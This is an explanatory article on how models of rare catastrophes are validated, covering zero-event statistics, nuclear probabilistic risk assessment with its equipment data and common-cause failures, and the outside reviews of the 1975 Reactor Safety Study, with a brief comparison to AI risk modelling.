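# Validating models of rare catastrophes in terrorism insurance, nuclear risk and seismic hazard

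## How can anyone check a model of an event that has almost never happened?

Catastrophe risk models estimate how often disasters of a given size will occur and how much harm they will do. Insurers use them for terrorist attacks, nuclear regulators for reactor accidents, and seismologists for violent earthquake shaking. In all three fields, the events that matter most have happened a few times or never, so nobody can check the models by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

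Checking predictions against outcomes works well when there are many cases. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), an American study of how to test computer simulations, compares two ways to forecast the daily high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. A forecast that repeats today's high is within 14 degrees Fahrenheit of tomorrow's on 90 percent of days, while the National Weather Service forecast is within 6. Over enough days, it is clear which method is better. There is no such record for a chemical attack on a business district, a melted reactor core, or the shaking that a dam will experience once in ten thousand years, but people still have to make decisions using estimates of these risks.

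Underwriters of terrorism insurance, which covers buildings, their contents and the people who work in them, usually consult commercial software that simulates attacks and the resulting losses. They use the results to decide what premium to charge, how much property to cover within a few blocks of a likely target, and how much reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) their company needs against one very large loss.

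Nuclear regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use estimates of how often a plant's reactor core will be damaged to judge whether a design or a proposed change to a plant is safe enough, and which weak points deserve attention first. Analysts produce these estimates with fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could cause it. Regulators seldom rely on the estimate alone. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a critical review of such assessments, notes that engineers also use design reviews, operating experience and expert judgement.

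Seismologists estimate how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level by adding up the contributions of all the earthquakes that might affect it. Structural engineers and the committees that write building codes use these estimates. Many codes require an ordinary building to withstand a level that shaking at the site should exceed about once in 475 years. For a nuclear plant or a large dam, engineers may use a level that shaking should exceed once in 10,000 years or even less often.

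### Risk, frequency and validation

The same definition of risk works for all three fields. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences.

Suppose an insurer's list has three entries: a $10 million loss expected 0.02 times a year, a $100 million loss expected 0.004 times a year, and a $1 billion loss expected 0.001 times a year. These rates are called annual frequencies. The inverse of an annual frequency is a return period, so the billion-dollar loss has a return period of 1,000 years. The term "return period" misleads people, since a 100-year flood can happen two years in a row and has only a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a given century.

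Adding up the frequencies, starting with the worst loss, gives the number of losses the insurer should expect each year at or above each size: 0.001 of $1 billion or more, 0.005 of $100 million or more, and 0.025 of $10 million or more. A graph of these totals against the size of the loss is an exceedance curve. Seismologists draw the same graph with ground shaking in place of dollars. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the curve itself is the risk and that a single figure is "not a big enough concept". The insurer's average loss of $1.6 million a year, for example, doesn't show that $1 million of it comes from the billion-dollar event, which has the least evidence behind it.

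Checking such a curve involves two tasks, which the National Research Council distinguishes. Verification determines whether a computer program correctly solves the model's equations. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. An insurer can verify that its software adds up simulated losses correctly without learning anything about whether attackers would cause them. The intended use matters because it determines how much error a user can tolerate. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that must have fewer than 1 dangerous fault per million flight hours. If analysts estimate 0.8 faults per million hours, an error of 0.2 is enough to make an unsafe system look safe.

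Any estimate of this sort also has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world. A seismologist who knew the exact frequency of large earthquakes would still not know in which year the next one will come. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, in this case about the frequency itself, and more evidence could reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick treated frequency as a measurable quantity and probability as a degree of confidence about it. They therefore expressed a risk in full as a family of curves. From these an analyst can read, for example, that she is 90 percent confident that losses above some level occur no more often than once in 500 years. Validating a rare-event model mostly means trying to narrow the range of these curves.

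### What a quiet record is worth

A record with no events can be used to estimate an upper bound on their frequency. Suppose events arrive independently at a constant annual frequency f. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−fT). That chance is 5 percent when f is about 3/T, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher frequency, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5 percent, so 3/T is the 95 percent upper bound on f. Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no deaths in n operations that the true risk could still be as high as 3/n.

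For a surgeon with 300 patients, the rule gives a useful ceiling of 1 percent. The rule is less practical for catastrophes, because supporting a claim of 1 event in 10,000 years at this level of confidence takes 30,000 years without one, about six times the length of written history. The table gives the chance of a record with no events at three frequencies.

| Length of record | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
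|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 30,000 years | practically 0 | 5.0% | 74.1% |

A hundred quiet years are almost certain whether the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, so they barely help to distinguish the two. They are only 1.009 times as likely at the lower frequency, and it would take about 25,600 quiet years for that ratio to reach 10. Rae and colleagues make the same point about a plant whose analysts predict one accident in a million years, calling forty years of safe operation "negligible evidence" that the analysts were right. A plant a thousand times as dangerous would still have a 96 percent chance of running for forty years without an accident.

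An accident would be far more informative, but we would get that evidence only once the catastrophe had happened. One accident in those 100 years would be about ten times as likely under the higher frequency as under the lower.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and argued that the non-occurrence of an event is evidence like any other. They are formally right, but the evidence can be weak. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that annual probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely. After 100 quiet years, the theorem raises her confidence in the lower figure from 50 percent to 50.2 percent, so her conclusion is still almost entirely her initial opinion. Starting with no opinion does not solve the problem, because statisticians have more than one convention for expressing that, and the conventions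 give different results. With a flat starting distribution, her average estimate after 100 quiet years is 1 in 100 a year; with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is 1 in 200. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, analysts do better to use all the information they have, and substituting a cautious 95 percent bound can backfire when the bound goes into further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that an analyst who combines several such bounds ends up more pessimistic than the 5 percent level implies.

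The same weakness affects estimates for accidents that nobody has imagined. Critics of early reactor studies said they worried more about missing scenarios than listed ones. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts could add a category for "other" scenarios and estimate its frequency from the fact that none had yet occurred. This quantifies the worry, but the 3/T rule applies to this category too, and the upper limit it sets may be far above the frequencies of the listed scenarios.

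For very small numbers there is a further difficulty, and it lies in the argument behind the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's probability of catastrophe holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think a flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, too low, since one statistical estimate implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received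 as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

If a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a flaw in it probably means that the danger is greater than reported, because almost any alternative figure is higher. With a moderate probability, a flaw might just as well mean that the danger is smaller. The effect shrinks as the estimate grows, but it is still present for reactor accidents. If an analyst calculates 1 in 100,000 a year, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw conceals a true figure of 1 in 1,000, the overall estimate about doubles. A second, independent argument for the original figure reduces this increase.

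### Two ways round the silence

Nobody can wait 30,000 years to check these models, but people can either collect more years of observations from other places or test what goes into the final number rather than the number itself.

Analysts can accumulate more years of observation by pooling records from many sites. A fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years, and 300 widely scattered earthquake sites accumulate 30,000 site-years in a century. Kaplan and Garrick describe how pooling works for unplanned turbine shutdowns at a single plant. The analyst uses the records of similar plants to estimate how much plants differ from one another, then uses the plant's own record to estimate where it falls within that spread.

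Pooling records from different sites works only if the sites are similar. If 99 of 100 reactors have an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and the other has a frequency of 1 in 100, the fleet average is about 1 in 9,000. That figure describes none of the reactors and could falsely reassure the owner of the bad one. The records must also be independent. Neighbouring sites shake in the same earthquake, so ten of them provide much less information than ten independent records. Terrorism records are even harder to pool, because attackers choose their targets, and guards at one building may send them to another. Past years must also resemble future ones, which is doubtful for equipment that ages and adversaries who learn.

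Another way to avoid the wait is to test the model's parts. Suppose a core damage accident requires a loss of power (once in 10 years), the failure of a main pump (1 start in 100) and the failure of a backup pump (also 1 in 100). The model multiplies these to get 1 in 100,000 a year, which no plant's history can confirm. But the pump failure rates can be tested. By the rule of three, 300 starts without a failure show with 95% confidence that a pump's failure rate is below 1 in 100, and monthly tests of 25 pumps supply that many starts in a year. The National Research Council recommends beginning with the smallest components because their models are simpler and data on them cost less to collect.

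The pump tests cannot show that the parts combine as the model assumes. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If one in ten main pump failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood in the room they share, the accident is about ten times as frequent as the model predicts, even though both pumps passed their tests. The model's list of parts must also be complete, and the parts must behave in the accident as they did in the tests.

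That last condition is a matter of extrapolation, which the National Research Council illustrates with falling balls. Experimenters time the fall of a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 metres, and use the results to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, which is reassuring, but its surface is different, and the experimenters have dropped nothing from above 60 metres. The Council describes how much to widen the margin of error in such a case as an open research question. The same question arises in modelling a reactor pump in a steam-filled room or a city block hit by a bomb larger than any on record.

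### Tests that stand in for harm from AI

Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence have lately run into this problem too. An AI hazard proxy is a test whose score people take as a sign of how much real-world harm an AI system could cause or help to cause, such as a set of hacking exercises or an exam on work with dangerous viruses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), which adopts Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, stresses that such scores are inputs to a risk model and never its output, because a score has no units of harm or likelihood. To turn a score into a frequency, someone must add assumptions about who would misuse the system, against whom, and with what success. The resulting estimate cannot be checked against past events, because the catastrophes that AI risk models address, and are meant to help prevent,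 have not occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, contrasts this with flood insurance, where modellers can compare estimates with flood records. Pooling records across similar systems helps less than it does for reactors, since developers replace their AI systems within months and no two generations are clearly "similar".

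Insurers, nuclear regulators and seismologists have developed several substitutes for the missing record of catastrophes. They examine equipment failures and near misses, call in outside reviewers, look for geological traces of past shaking, simulate earthquakes, and extrapolate from frequent small events to rare large ones. They also compare rival models, and some places require a regulator to approve a model before it can be used to set prices.

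## How do engineers build a reactor accident probability from equipment records?

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates how often a reactor accident should happen by combining the probabilities of the equipment failures and human errors that would lead to it. Its main result is usually the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core.

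Engineers used this indirect method because they had no accidents to count. When the NRC finished the first full PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975, American reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, engineers could conclude from that record only that melting was rarer than about once in 67 reactor-years.

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces this approach to 1953, when the head of statistics for General Electric at the Hanford plutonium reactors described a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts could study each link separately and then combine the results. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities this way, because its statisticians did not know reactors, its engineers did not know statistics, and nobody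 could imagine all the paths to failure. In the 1960s the nuclear industry borrowed the fault tree, a way of organising those paths, from the Minuteman missile programme.

### From one upset to core damage

A PRA begins with a list of initiating events, which are upsets that force a reactor to shut down. The reactor is still in danger after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and that heat must be removed. The 1975 study sorted these events into losses of coolant, in which a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes, and transients, which are all the other upsets.

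Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once in ten years. An event tree lays out what could happen next as a series of branches. The first branch is whether the control rods stop the chain reaction. If they do, the second is whether the emergency cooling works. The path where both work ends safely, and the other two end in core damage.

A fault tree traces one of those failures back to its causes. Suppose the plant has two identical emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and both draw water through the same valve. Emergency cooling fails if the valve sticks shut, or if pump A and pump B both fail. Analysts draw these relationships as "or" and "and" gates, then use software to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are sufficient for the accident. They multiply the probabilities within each combination and add the results to get the core damage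 frequency.

| What fails after the water supply is lost | Calculation | Core damage accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods | 0.1 × 0.00001 | 1 |
| Shared valve | 0.1 × 0.00002 | 2 |
| Both pumps | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10 |
| Total | | 13 |

The total is one accident in about 77,000 years. A real PRA has many more initiating events and can have thousands of cut sets, but the arithmetic is the same.

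### Where the failure rates come from

Analysts use Bayes' theorem to combine a plant's own record with those of similar plants. Suppose the other plants' records are given the same weight as 2 failures in 1,000 hours of running, and the plant's own pump has failed once in 3,000 hours. If the analyst expresses the other plants' records as a gamma distribution, the standard choice for failures per hour, the update adds the failures and the hours to give 3 failures in 4,000 hours, or 0.00075 per hour. There is a 90 percent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.0002 and 0.0016 per hour.

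The estimate depends on how much weight the outside experience gets. If that experience had counted as 20 failures in 10,000 hours, the same rate with ten times the evidence, the estimate would have been 21 failures in 13,000 hours, or 0.0016 per hour. The counts need not be whole numbers. NRC training material treats earlier experience with losses of off-site power as 1.58 events in 43.96 reactor-years, about one every 28 years. For equipment that has to start on demand, analysts count starts instead of hours and use a beta distribution, which is just as easy to update.

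In the United States, plants report equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Idaho National Laboratory reviews and codes the reports for the NRC and publishes industry averages. The current edition, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), mostly uses data from 2006 to 2020, about 1,500 reactor-years of operation. The NRC plans to use data through 2025 in the next edition. The table gives four of the published rates, with the range that contains the middle 90 percent of each distribution.

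| Failure | Failures and attempts, 2006–2020 | Average per 10,000 attempts | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby motor-driven pump does not start | 227 in 410,593 | 5.9 | 1.1 to 14 |
| Emergency diesel generator does not start | 136 in 61,363 | 22 | 15 to 30 |
| Standby turbine-driven pump does not start | 105 in 22,512 | 53 | 4.6 to 147 |
| Check valve does not open | 0 in 44,791 | 0.11 | 0.0004 to 0.43 |

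For the pumps and generators, the width of the range mainly reflects how much plants differ, and it strongly affects how far a plant's own record can move its estimate. If a plant's diesel generators fail 3 times in 300 starts, their failure rate is more than four times the average. But the published distribution for diesels is narrow, so the update raises the estimate only from 22 to 24 failures per 10,000 starts. The same record for a motor-driven pump would more than double the estimate, from 5.9 to 13. If one plant's diesels really are much worse than the rest, its estimate will take a long time to reflect that.

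These are still very good data by the standards of rare-event modelling, but the evidence is thinner for the failures that matter most in a severe accident. Safety valves on the main cooling circuit of pressurized water reactors, the more common American type, had to open only four times in real events from 1988 to 2020, and twice they did not close again. The published failure rate is 4 percent because the analysts combined those four cases with prior experience worth about half a failure in 56 attempts. Ma and colleagues list no counts for ruptures of pumps and valves. Their rate for a large external leak is 7 percent of the rate for a small one, for both check valves and turbine-driven pumps, so the large-leak rates rest on a fixed ratio instead of the observations used elsewhere in the table.

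Outsiders can do little to check how the laboratory coded each failure, because only the institute's members, the NRC and the laboratory can use the underlying database. According to Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, the industry also widely uses the published averages as generic inputs to its own probabilistic risk assessments. The NRC uses its own risk models to check plant owners' analyses, but where both start from the same failure rates, their agreement is not evidence that the rates are right.

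### Failures that share a cause

The example so far treats the two pumps as independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated oil or a maintenance error that the same crew makes twice. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but 1 time in 1,000 the failure is shared, and both pumps fail with probability

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

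or about 1 in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000. In the example plant, the pumps' contribution rises from 10 to 108 accidents per million years, and the total from 13 to 111.

A third identical pump would not help much. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing all of them from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. But if the shared cause disables all three, the chance remains about 1 in 1,000.

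Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason. To estimate how often it happens, analysts search failure reports for events in which two or more components of the same system failed or degraded close together in time from one cause. They then calculate alpha factors, the fractions of all failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Finally, they combine the counts with a prior distribution drawn from many kinds of equipment.

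For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the shared fraction is much smaller than a tenth. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate it at 1.07 percent of failure events in a group of two, and 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat. Even at 1.07 percent, shared failures dominate the result. At the published pump failure rate, two independent failures would coincide about once in 2.9 million attempts, while a shared failure would occur once in 80,000 to 160,000 attempts, depending on how the analyst assumes the pumps are tested. The more reliable the individual pumps are, the more the answer depends on the shared fraction, which is estimated from far less data than the individual failure rate.

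The data are also getting scarcer. The laboratory recorded 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001, of which 25 were complete, meaning that the whole group of components failed. From 2017 to 2020 it recorded 13, of which 2 were complete. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make estimation increasingly difficult and think analysts may need a new method.

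When there are no recorded events, the estimate is the prior. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives an example involving the turbine-driven pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators in certain reactors. The laboratory had estimated a 0.6 percent chance that a failure to start would affect both pumps in a pair. It then found that it had included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure is impossible. Only five reactors had two, and those pumps had no failures to start of any kind in fifteen years. The corrected estimate is 2 percent, which is the same as the prior and more than three times the original estimate.

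The prior depends on which years the analysts count. It fell from 4 percent to 2 percent when they replaced data from 1991–2005 with data from 1997–2015. Successive updates have dropped the 1980s and then most of the 1990s, because common-cause events were more frequent then. Dropping those years is reasonable if plants have permanently improved, but they contain the relevant evidence if some of the old causes could return as equipment ages or maintenance budgets shrink.

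### Human error

Operators can cause an accident by shutting the wrong valve, or prevent one by finding another source of water. The published industry averages don't cover how operators respond to an accident, so analysts estimate the probability of operator error separately. In SPAR-H, a method the NRC developed, an analyst starts with a standard error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem or 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, shortage of time and poor written procedures.

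Suppose the crew in the example can save the core after both pumps fail if they realise in time that they need to connect another water supply. Extreme stress multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 5 and a poor procedure multiplies it by another 5, so they fail to realise it 25 percent of the time. An analyst who judged the stress to be high rather than extreme would use 2 instead of 5 for stress and get 10 percent. The pumps would then contribute 11 accidents per million years instead of 27.

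Few records could settle such a disagreement, because crews have rarely faced these situations. Analysts can count the mistakes crews make when they practise on simulators, but crews expect something to go wrong there, unlike on an ordinary night shift.

### What good equipment records cannot test

Even if all these estimates were exact, the core damage frequency could still be badly wrong, because equipment records test only the inputs to a PRA, not its structure.

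The logic of the tree might be wrong. The example assumes that one pump is enough to cool the core. If the core needs both, cooling fails whenever either pump does, which is about 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000. Thousands of successful pump starts would not reveal the error. Engineers have to check this assumption with calculations and experiments on how heat and water behave in a reactor.

The tree might also omit some failure scenarios, which engineers call the completeness problem. Bartel quotes a letter from Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, who doubted both that analysts had identified all the ways a plant could fail and that they had adequate failure rates. Fifty years of record-keeping have greatly reduced the doubt about rates but have helped much less with missing scenarios, because a component database covers only failures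 that someone has already decided to track.

External events combine several of these difficulties. Suppose that once in 2,000 years a flood would cut off the example plant's normal water supply and submerge both pumps. Such floods would cause 500 accidents per million years, more than four times the total from everything else, but the pumps' test records contain no sign of this risk. Hydrologists have to estimate how often the flood occurs, just as seismologists estimate how often strong shaking occurs, and both lack long records. In 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan disabled emergency generators at several reactors at once.

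Analysts mostly report uncertainty about the inputs. Idaho National Laboratory teaches them to use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a value for each failure rate from its distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the rates matters. It doesn't reflect errors such as a flood left out of the tree or a mistaken assumption about the pumps, because every run uses the same tree. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave a range of a factor of five either way for its accident probabilities. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis later judged that range far too narrow.

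### Can the ranking be right when the total is wrong?

Defenders of PRA often reply that the total is its least important result. According to Bartel, examining the scenarios lets analysts find a plant's weak points and decide where to spend resources. If all the estimates in the example were three times too low, the pumps would still be the biggest problem. They account for most of the total with or without common-cause failure, 77 percent in one case and 97 percent in the other.

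This argument is good when the errors are similar across the tree. It also explains why an engineer can learn a lot from drawing a fault tree before adding any numbers. The shared valve is a weak point whatever its failure rate.

The objection is that the errors are usually not similar. The pump figures come from hundreds of thousands of starts, while figures for ruptures, failures with a shared cause and human error come from a few events or from judgement. If the estimate of the valve's failure probability were a hundred times too low, the valve would contribute 200 accidents per million years, more than the pumps. The flood would contribute more than either, but it is not on the list, so nobody would spend money on it.

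An engineer with a correct ranking can still choose the wrong repair. One who assumes that pumps fail independently would add a third identical pump to the example plant, which would help very little if a tenth of failures are shared. A pump of a different design, in another room and with its own water supply, would help far more.

Regulators also use the numbers themselves. When a plant's owner asks to change its licence, the NRC looks at how much the change would raise the calculated core damage frequency. Under guidance first issued in 1998, it would not normally consider a change that added more than 10 accidents per million reactor-years. An error in the calculated increase can therefore lead to the wrong decision on a request, even if it doesn't affect the ranking.

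## What did outside reviewers find in the first reactor risk study?

Outside reviewers of a fault tree can look for mistakes that equipment records cannot show, such as a missing scenario or a bad assumption about shared failures. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 received an unusual amount of this scrutiny, so its history is a fair way to judge what outside review can do. Critics of nuclear power, a government panel and the power industry all reviewed it within about four years. A reactor accident then tested some of its conclusions, and the NRC later redid much of the analysis.

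### What the study claimed

The study is also called WASH-1400, its report number, or the Rasmussen report, after Norman Rasmussen, the MIT nuclear engineer who directed it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted it. Government researchers had estimated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. Attempts to estimate the probability of such an accident had failed badly. One contractor concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation, while another method gave a probability of less than one in 100 million. The commission's leaders hoped that a better calculation would show the public how unlikely these disasters were.

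Rasmussen and nearly 60 experts analysed two reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They estimated how often the core would melt, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would harm. Their central estimate was 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. They applied the results to 100 reactors, which at the central rate would have one melt every 200 years on average.

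The study's estimate of the chance of a melt was far from reassuring at the time, since most nuclear experts had thought a melt was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen himself had given that figure in 1973, before his team had done much fault-tree work. The team also found that small pipe breaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe rupture that had preoccupied regulators. More reassuringly, the team calculated that most melts would kill few people or none.

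The executive summary compared reactors with air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites, and made nuclear power look far safer than almost anything else. According to Wellock, James Ramey, a commissioner and strong supporter of nuclear power, added the comparison while the commission was still planning the study. In a 1975 press release, the NRC told the public that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. The commissioners later quoted the release in a policy statement that their chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with a calculated one that had very large uncertainties.

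Before publishing, Rasmussen's team asked for outside comments on its August 1974 draft, and about 90 organisations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages. The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) explains that the team decided most of the comments needed no response, in some cases because the commenter had misread the report or disagreed without offering evidence. The estimated probability of a core melt fell only from 6 to 5 in 100,000.

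The estimated consequences changed much more. The estimate of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft was wrong about how quickly weathering removes radioactive caesium. The increases the team listed included factors of 5, 6, 7 and 10, although it wrote that all but one of the predicted consequences had stayed within the draft's error band, a factor of 3 either way. The draft's error bands were therefore too narrow for some results a year after the draft appeared.

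### The Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group co-founded by the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, had commented on the draft. In 1977 it published a 200-page critique, written by thirteen people, of the final study. Kendall gave the group's view on television in January 1979, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He called the study's central findings "technically bankrupt" and thought that nobody could yet calculate the absolute probability of a reactor accident, partly because engineers had too little experience with reactors. He did not accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty, but he believed that the Atomic Energy Commission had received the favorable report on reactor safety that it badly needed.

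Kendall argued that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were dangerous, but he did not claim to have shown that they were and conceded that "it may not even be true". He wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating reactor and shut some of them down. His argument depends on who has the burden of proof. If owners must show that a reactor is safe, an unreliable estimate is a serious problem for them even if no critic can supply a better one.

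### The Lewis group

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that oversaw the NRC, was also unhappy with how people were using the study. Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much companies must pay after a nuclear accident, had cited it in Congress. At Udall's request, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

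The other members were Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Fredrik Zachariasen of Caltech. The NRC deliberately chose some critics of the study, some defenders and some newcomers. It asked them to clarify what the study had achieved, assess the comments on it and the study team's replies, and advise on whether regulators should use such methods. Budnitz took a senior post at the NRC a month before the group reported, so the group was not entirely separate from the agency.

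After a year of work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the fault-tree method sound and the best available tool. They also criticised the NRC for ignoring the study's most useful results. The study had identified small pipe breaks, minor upsets and human error as important sources of risk, but the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this.

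The reviewers were much harsher about how Rasmussen's team had carried out the work. They found the report "inscrutable" because a reader could seldom follow a calculation from beginning to end, which made it hard to review. They also found that the team had evaded some good criticisms and left others unanswered. They blamed the critics as well, because responsible comments were "immersed in a sea of others" that lacked evidence or expertise. They thought the executive summary did not describe the report's contents and should never have been presented as its summary.

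The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the team had concluded. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had disabled many safety systems at once, and the team had added a calculation of what might have happened next. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The team instead treated that time as the average of a random process and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. By the same reasoning, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank would have about a one in seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

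The study's clearest mistake was how it treated common-cause failure. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If instead 1 percent of single failures disable all three, the probability is 1 in a million. The team could not say which model was right, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gives 1 in a billion.

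Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this step "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and the team had no reason to think the truth lay halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two figures is 1 in 2 million, about 500 times the team's answer.

The reviewers then compared the study with experience. A reactor of American design in Germany had failed a test of its shutdown system, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would fail when needed was about

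1/659 × 2/52 = 6 in 100,000,

which is four to five times the study's estimate. The error in the final figure was much smaller than the error in the rod calculation because the system can fail in other ways, and those dominated the total.

### Too narrow, but in which direction?

The group's main conclusion was that the error bounds on the accident probabilities were "greatly understated", because much of the data was sparse, the study team had dropped some uncertainties partway through the calculation, and it had extended the results for two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences between them. The reviewers were sure that an error factor of 5 was too small, but they did not propose another figure.

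The reviewers also could not say whether the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh the errors in each direction against each other. The team had made the estimate too high by often using the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer and by giving operators little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. Other problems made it too low, especially the treatment of common-cause failure and the possibility of missing scenarios.

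Wider bounds can raise the expected number of accidents even when the best guess stays the same. The team's best guess, 1 in 20,000, was a median, meaning that the true value was equally likely to be higher or lower. The team used a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With 90 percent bounds a factor of 5 either way, the average of this distribution is 1.6 times the median, or 1 in 12,000. With bounds a factor of 25 either way, the average is 6.8 times the median, or about 1 in 3,000.

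The reviewers disagreed about missing scenarios. Some argued that if the team had overlooked an important type of accident, partial versions of it should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation. They therefore thought omissions might raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Von Hippel doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accident sequences in so complex a machine and be highly confident that the total was far below the limit set by experience. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a melt put that limit at only about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which supports his caution.

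The power industry thought the group had been too pessimistic. EPRI, the utilities' research institute and Loewenstein's employer, published a reply arguing that the study could not have underestimated the risk by as much as a factor of 4. EPRI's best estimate was that the study's average was 12 times too high. Applied to 1 in 20,000, these factors give a worst case of roughly 1 in 5,000 and a best guess of roughly 1 in 240,000.

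However, EPRI agreed with the group on the most important point and concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. If the study's uncertainty estimate was that far off, readers had reason to be careful with a new upper limit from similar methods. EPRI and Kendall's group also had opposing interests in the answer.

### The NRC's retreat and Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out copies of the study only with the group's report. Staff could still use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision.

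People interpreted this statement very differently. Kendall thought it had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe, while a Westinghouse executive on the same programme insisted that the NRC had withdrawn nothing important. The commissioners had explicitly supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, yet in 1990 a review committee recalled that the NRC had told its staff to avoid the study and its methods.

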